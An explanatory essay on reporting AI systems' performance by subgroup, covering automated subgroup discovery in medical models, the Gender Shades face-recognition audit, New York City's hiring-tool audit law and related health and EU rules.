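A breakdown by age, sex and race may reassure readers while a system fails on a group that nobody listed. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, looked for such groups in the records of 60,998 hospital stays. They had built a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, with an overall AUC of 0.986. Their software found the 10% of stays on which the model did worst, then searched for short descriptions of those patients using up to three of 91 features.

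Thirteen groups had significantly poorer results after correction for the number of comparisons. The lowest AUC was 0.81, for 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by more than one feature, so a table that breaks results down by one feature at a time would have missed them. None of the 13 was defined by age or sex, although both were among the 91 features.

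An exhaustive search of pairs of features found 748 poorly performing groups, including those 13. A list of 748 is too long to be useful, and even the shorter list has some near-duplicates. Some of the low figures may come from how AUC works rather than from a fault in the model. Patients with both sepsis and respiratory failure, another of the 13 groups, are probably nearly all at high risk, so they are hard to rank against each other. But when the researchers gave the model more training data on the patients with anaemia and lung disease, its AUC rose for that group and for patients overall, so at least part of that failure was fixable.

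Images have fewer recorded features to search, so software has to group them by appearance. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They first created a known fault by adding artificial hospital tags linked to the diagnosis in the training images. The software had no information about the tags, but it found groups whose accuracy matched that of the tagged and untagged images. Breaking the results down by a different, recorded feature did not reveal the problem.

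On real X-rays, the model was about 90% accurate on most of the discovered groups but below 60% on some. None of the groups based on the 20 recorded attributes had accuracy that low. The discovered groups did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity. To limit the effect of luck, the researchers formed the groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another.

In the skin data, the software found a group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones on which the model was only 5% accurate. The model must have called at least 680 of the harmless lesions malignant. This accuracy figure can mislead a reader because the software sorts images partly by the model's predictions. Where cancer is rare, any group made up mostly of lesions the model called malignant will consist largely of false alarms. The result is worth investigating, but it is not comparable with an accuracy figure for women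 or for people over 60.

A report can combine the two approaches by giving results for standard categories and then for a few groups that a search found and fresh data confirmed. It should also give the number of groups the search examined. Even after a search finds a group, people can misjudge what its members have in common, as Johnson's students often did.

### Compared with no breakdown

Leaving out the group results would avoid some of these mistakes but not the problems behind them. In the comparison of vendors C and D, the overall score was the misleading figure. An overall score also depends on the mix and difficulty of the cases, so it can mislead someone comparing two hospitals just as a group score can mislead someone comparing two groups.

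Even a rough result for a group is usually useful. With only 50 cases from the group, a report could still estimate model A's accuracy on it at between about 57% and 83%, well below the 97% for the majority. Without a group result, a reader would know only that the model's accuracy on the group was at least 13%.

A false alarm usually does less harm than a missed failure, provided that someone checks it. A fresh sample of 200 cases would measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 5.5 points. If nobody checks, a buyer may reject a sound system, or readers may conclude that a group is inherently hard to diagnose. Checking is impossible when the cases do not exist. For the six Hispanic women over 80, one patient moves the score by 17 points, so saying that there were too few patients to judge would be more useful than giving a percentage.

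The case for a breakdown is therefore strongest when evaluators choose a handful of groups in advance and have a few hundred cases in each. It is weaker for a page of 32 raw percentages, many of them based on fewer than 25 people. Most readers of such a page would do better with estimates adjusted to reduce noise from small samples, along with the number of cases for each.

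## When group results must be published

Sound figures for each group still have to reach someone who can act on them. In an experiment, researchers give participants a table and ask them to make a choice. Once results are published, the reader may be a rival company, a city inspector, a job applicant or nobody, and few researchers have tracked who reads them. Two cases are well documented. In one, an audit named the companies whose products did badly, and improvements soon followed. In the other, New York City required employers to publish group results for their hiring software, but most of the public can't find the reports.

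### Companies that an audit named

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results of *Gender Shades* to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before The New York Times reported them. All three companies released new versions of their products. IBM took 66 days from the first notice, and the other two took about 190.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits of members of parliament. They also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company.

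| Error rate in August 2018 (%) | All faces | Change since May 2017 (points) | Darker-skinned women | Change since May 2017 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.5 | −5.7 | 1.5 | −19.3 |
| Face++ | 1.6 | −8.3 | 4.1 | −30.4 |
| IBM | 4.4 | −7.7 | 17.0 | −17.7 |
| Kairos | 6.6 | No 2017 test | 22.5 | No 2017 test |
| Amazon | 8.7 | No 2017 test | 31.4 | No 2017 test |

The three named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group that the audit singled out. These women were about a fifth of the portraits, and their lower error rate accounts for roughly three-quarters of the overall improvement at Microsoft and Face++ and about half at IBM. A company relying on an ordinary test set would have had much less reason to reduce these errors. On the IJB-A benchmark, which has far fewer darker-skinned women, Microsoft's 19-point gain for them would have raised its overall score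 by less than a point.

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit led the companies to give the problem priority. The best evidence for this is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so the table shows that they were worse in 2018, not that they had improved more slowly. The five companies also differ in size, customers and training data. Face analysis was getting better across the industry, so some of the improvement might have happened without the audit.

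Amazon probably improved more slowly than IBM. To have matched IBM's improvement on darker-skinned women, its product would have had to misclassify 49% of them in 2017, which is about as bad as guessing at random and far worse than any result in the first audit. The equivalent figure for Kairos is 40%, which is less implausible.

Kairos is also a possible counterexample to the idea that only named companies respond. Its chief executive said the company had released a new algorithm, inspired by the research, in October, two months after the follow-up test, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. If companies outside the audit were also reading it, the comparison exaggerates how much naming matters and understates the effect of publishing the results.

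It is also unclear how far the improvements extend beyond this test. The companies did not have the portraits, but the first paper described how to assemble them, so a company could have tuned its product to similar faces. When IBM repeated the audit, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM's rate was lower because it counted only the cases in which its product was at least 99% confident. A fix for one task also may not carry over to another. When NIST tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

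### What New York employers must publish

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. Since July 2023, employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of their website. The summary must give the number of applicants, the share the tool selected and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It must also give the number of applicants whose sex or race was not recorded.

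A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Auditing the Audits*. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio. The city's official guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act when an audit suggests a problem, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

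An impact ratio does not measure how accurately a tool judges a group. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 for every large group, and so would a tool that judged men very well and women very badly, provided it passed equal shares of each. But a tool that judged everyone correctly could have a ratio below 0.8 if the groups' qualifications differed. So an applicant can learn from the summary how often the tool passes people like them, but not how often it misjudges them.

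Ratios for small groups are unstable here too. In DCWP's sample table, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

For tools that give scores instead of selecting people, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for a company that sells these audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can miss bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men have the ten highest scores. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but an employer that interviews the top ten will interview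 no women.

### How many employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers. They searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices telling applicants about the tool. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

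That 5% is not a compliance rate, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that has nothing to publish. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company had kept its tools out of hiring for New York jobs to comply. The sample also leans towards companies that recruit Cornell graduates.

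Employers have a reason not to publish a ratio below 0.8, because a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in court. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8, which is about what one would expect if employers often withheld their audits. The researchers cannot rule out that the tools were fair, but some of the auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short. Players with low numbers also withheld them in the disclosure game that Jin, Luca and Martin studied.

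Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. A single audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if just one is low, so this contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to.

Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, this was true of most applicants. Suppose that in the example of 100 men and 100 women there were another 30 applicants of unknown sex. If all 30 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 130, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.62. If all 30 were women whom the tool selected, the ratio would rise to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, on the least favourable assumption about applicants with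 missing information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. If the applicants resembled those whose details were known, the figure would be 28%.

The rules allow audits to use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and about 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Most reports used data from real applicants, but the rules let auditors pool data from many employers, so readers often could not tell whether any of it came from the employer that posted the report. This matters because employers set their own cut-off scores, and the same tool can treat groups equally at one cut-off and unequally at another.

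### Who read the reports

The law was meant to let job seekers avoid employers with biased tools or ask for another way to apply. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the student study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find the audits or use them. Students who failed to find an audit had clicked through an average of 19 pages. Employers posted the audits in page footers, in FAQs and among privacy notices and diversity statements. None of the reports explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide.

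Even an applicant who understood an impact ratio of 0.85 would have nothing to compare it with. Employers don't have to offer another way to apply, and no law requires them to publish the same figures for their human recruiters, whose figures might be better or worse.

The other intended reader was DCWP, which can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. DCWP's reviewers had not used the department's own workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office.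 The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached it.

These problems concerned compliance, such as whether a summary contained what the rules require. A reviewer could do that job perfectly and never ask whether a tool was passing over Black women. The figures still show how much a trained official can miss when legally required to check a document. The officials did worse than the state auditors, who knew they were looking for mistakes.

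DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. It has since gained more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

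Meanwhile, publishing a bad figure has become riskier. New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to say expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains. An executive order in April 2025 moved federal policy the other way, telling agencies to give cases based on effects alone low priority. The New York amendment gives employers more reason to fix a biased tool, but also more reason to decide that the city's law doesn't cover it. Illinois has, since January 2026, banned the use of AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, whether or not anyone publishes a ratio, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

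### Hospitals and European buyers

Health care has the most explicit advice on how to present group results. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the 29 recommendations of STANDING Together, an international project that drew on more than 350 people from 58 countries, including clinicians, data scientists, regulators and patients. Under these recommendations, developers should decide in advance which groups a product might put at risk. They should then report its performance for each group, with the uncertainty of each figure, so that readers can compare groups with one another and with the overall result. Where there are no data for a group, they should explain why. They should also look for failures in groups they had not thought of.

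The recommendations are based on expert agreement, reached through rounds of voting and a two-day meeting where each item needed 70% support. The project did not test whether readers make better decisions when shown results in this form. It cannot enforce its advice, but a regulator or research funder could require people to follow it.

Hospitals can also test products themselves, and group results are most often missing from these tests. Paige Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals, about two-thirds of which used predictive models. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own patients' data, but only 44% had checked them for bias. Most used models supplied by the company that made their electronic records system. The survey did not record how thorough the checks were or whether anyone acted on the results.

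Starting in January 2025, a US federal rule required makers of certified records systems to let users see details of the predictive tools the makers supplied, including measures of validity and fairness from testing. In December 2025, the office that issued the rule proposed dropping this requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation. A hospital that wants group results would be wise to require them in its contract instead of relying on the rule.

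The European Union's AI Act puts the duty to report group results on companies that provide high-risk systems, which include hiring software and many medical devices. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include, "where appropriate", the system's performance on the specific people or groups it is meant for, which gives the provider some room to leave this out. The technical file that regulators can inspect must give accuracy for specific groups as well as the expected overall accuracy. These duties were originally set to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so a buyer needs to check whether they apply to a particular vendor yet.

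### Pressure or paperwork

*Gender Shades* and New York's Local Law 144 both made group results public, but only *Gender Shades* had a visible effect, and the differences between them suggest why. *Gender Shades* chose the groups, ran every product on the same faces and printed the results side by side, so customers could see that Microsoft did better than IBM. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors together added to the pressure, because once one fixed its product the others looked worse. Under Local Law 144, each employer publishes its own figures on its own website, based on its own applicants or a pool of other employers' applicants. Two employers' ratios may differ because of the tools, the applicants or the cut-off scores, and readers can't tell which.

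IBM and Microsoft could also retrain the systems that the audit criticised, whereas Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, who mostly rent their tools from vendors and cannot change them. An employer with a bad ratio can complain to the vendor, switch to another, or stop using the tool. If many employers did this, vendors would be under pressure to improve their tools, but the students' search suggests that employers more often respond by publishing nothing.

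One famous success doesn't show that naming companies works in general. Researchers tend to follow up on audits that made headlines, and the companies in this audit sold a product whose failures were easy to understand and embarrassing to defend. An audit that found a nine-point gap in the detection of a rare lung disease might get no response.

A report does not need many readers to be useful. Job seekers did not read the New York audits, but researchers did, and their findings reached lawyers and journalists, who can explain them to everyone else. An employer that has to commission an audit also sees the results before anyone else and may act on them without telling the public, though nobody has measured how often that happens. But a published audit can offer false comfort. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared in its reports that tools had "passed", even when demographic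 data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

Several of their recommendations would make comparison easier with little extra work. Employers would send each audit to the enforcing agency, which would post them all on one public page in a machine-readable format. Each audit would identify the version of the tool, and employers could not replace last year's report with this year's. At present, readers cannot make even the simplest check of the law's effect. Thirteen of the 2023 reports had a successor in 2024, but without version numbers readers cannot tell whether a change in the ratios came from a better tool or from different applicants.
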